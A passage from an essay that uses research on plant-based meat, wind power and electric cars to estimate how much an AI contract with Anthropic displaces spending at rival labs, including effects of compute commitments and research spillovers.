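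The model's weakest part is its estimate of how readily people switch, which came mainly from surveys. Lusk later pointed to a study of actual store sales by Zhao and colleagues, in which a 1% cut in plant-based prices raised demand for beef by 0.003%. Caputo, Lusk and Blaustein‐Rejto (2025), in *Plant‐Based versus Conventional Meat in Food Away From Home Settings*, tried to improve on the earlier surveys by letting people choose several foods at once. According to Smith, in *Giving the Lie to The Great Meat Displacement Theory*, their work implied that a 5% cut in the price of plant-based beef would lower cattle numbers by 0.06% if restaurants made the cut, but raise them slightly if grocery stores did. The choices were still hypothetical, but both versions of the model suggest that cheaper plant-based meat barely changes the number of cattle.

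Making meat more expensive would probably do more. Budhathoki and McCluskey (2026), in *Demand Substitution Between Meat and Plant-Based Meat Alternatives Under Meat Taxes*, simulated a subsidy and a carbon tax using household purchases from 2021 to 2024. A subsidy of 10 cents a pound for plant-based products had a negligible effect on emissions, while a carbon tax cut beef consumption by 8% to 20%. York also thought a carbon tax would reduce fossil fuel use much more than adding other energy sources. A company that pays Anthropic is in effect subsidising the careful lab, but it cannot tax the others.

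### What carries over to AI

These studies show that a popular alternative can displace little of the harmful product, but the same displacement rate can have different consequences for AI. A wind farm emits almost nothing while it runs, so its r is close to zero, and it helps the climate a little even if York is right that each unit of non-fossil power displaces only 9% of a unit of fossil power. Anthropic trains frontier models itself, and for a buyer who sets r at 0.6, a contract that took only 9% of its value from rivals would do far more harm than good.

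York's result is more relevant to AI than California's because the AI market is growing. A company with a fixed AI budget resembles a grid with fixed demand, but most companies have been raising their AI budgets, some because Claude could do something new. Households don't usually use more electricity because a better wind turbine goes on sale. An AI purchase could therefore displace less of the competition than wind power does, even in the long run.

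The meat studies probably understate how much business Claude takes from rivals. For Claude's users, ChatGPT is a much closer substitute than a plant-based burger is for most beef eaters, and estimates of switching between AI models suggest the same. Claude has also become many companies' main AI product, while plant-based meat never grew into a large market. Virginia Tech's *From Hype to Habit* reports that US sales of refrigerated plant-based burgers had fallen 26% in a year by April 2025, while meat sales kept rising.

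Limits on supply also work differently in AI. A gas plant burns less fuel when wind power replaces its output, but when OpenAI loses a customer, it has usually already committed to paying for the chips that served that customer. It can sell the capacity to someone else or use it for research, much as a rancher can sell more steak when demand for ground beef falls. OpenAI's revenue could therefore fall well before its computing does. Over several years, it might order fewer chips.

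The careful lab's research could change the result in either direction. A commenter on the restaurant study argued that, for now, plant-based meat is sold mainly to fund research and larger factories that will make it cheaper and better. Early sales could then do good even if they displaced no meat. Similarly, suppose a $1 million contract with Anthropic funds safety research that makes rivals' models safer, and this does as much good as taking $200,000 from those rivals. The harm the contract does through Anthropic would then fall from $600,000 to $400,000, so r would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

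But an AI lab's discoveries can help its rivals build more capable models, whereas making plant-based burgers doesn't help ranchers raise cattle faster. If the research the contract funded instead did as much harm as giving rivals $200,000, r would rise to 0.8. Better algorithms have driven much of AI's recent progress, so this help to rivals could matter more than any similar effect in the other three markets.

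The electric-car result may carry over most directly. People who buy from Anthropic because they worry about AI would probably otherwise choose the lab they consider second most careful, just as many early electric-car buyers would have chosen an efficient gasoline car. Suppose a dollar spent at that lab does 80% as much harm as one spent at the average rival. If r is 0.6 and there is no spillover, the share of the contract that must come from that lab rises from 60% to 75%.

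A company that cares only about price and coding ability might otherwise have bought from a much less careful lab. If a dollar spent there does 1.5 times as much harm as one spent at the average rival, the required share falls to 40%. Anthropic could therefore do more good by winning a customer who has never thought about AI safety than one who chose it for its safety focus.
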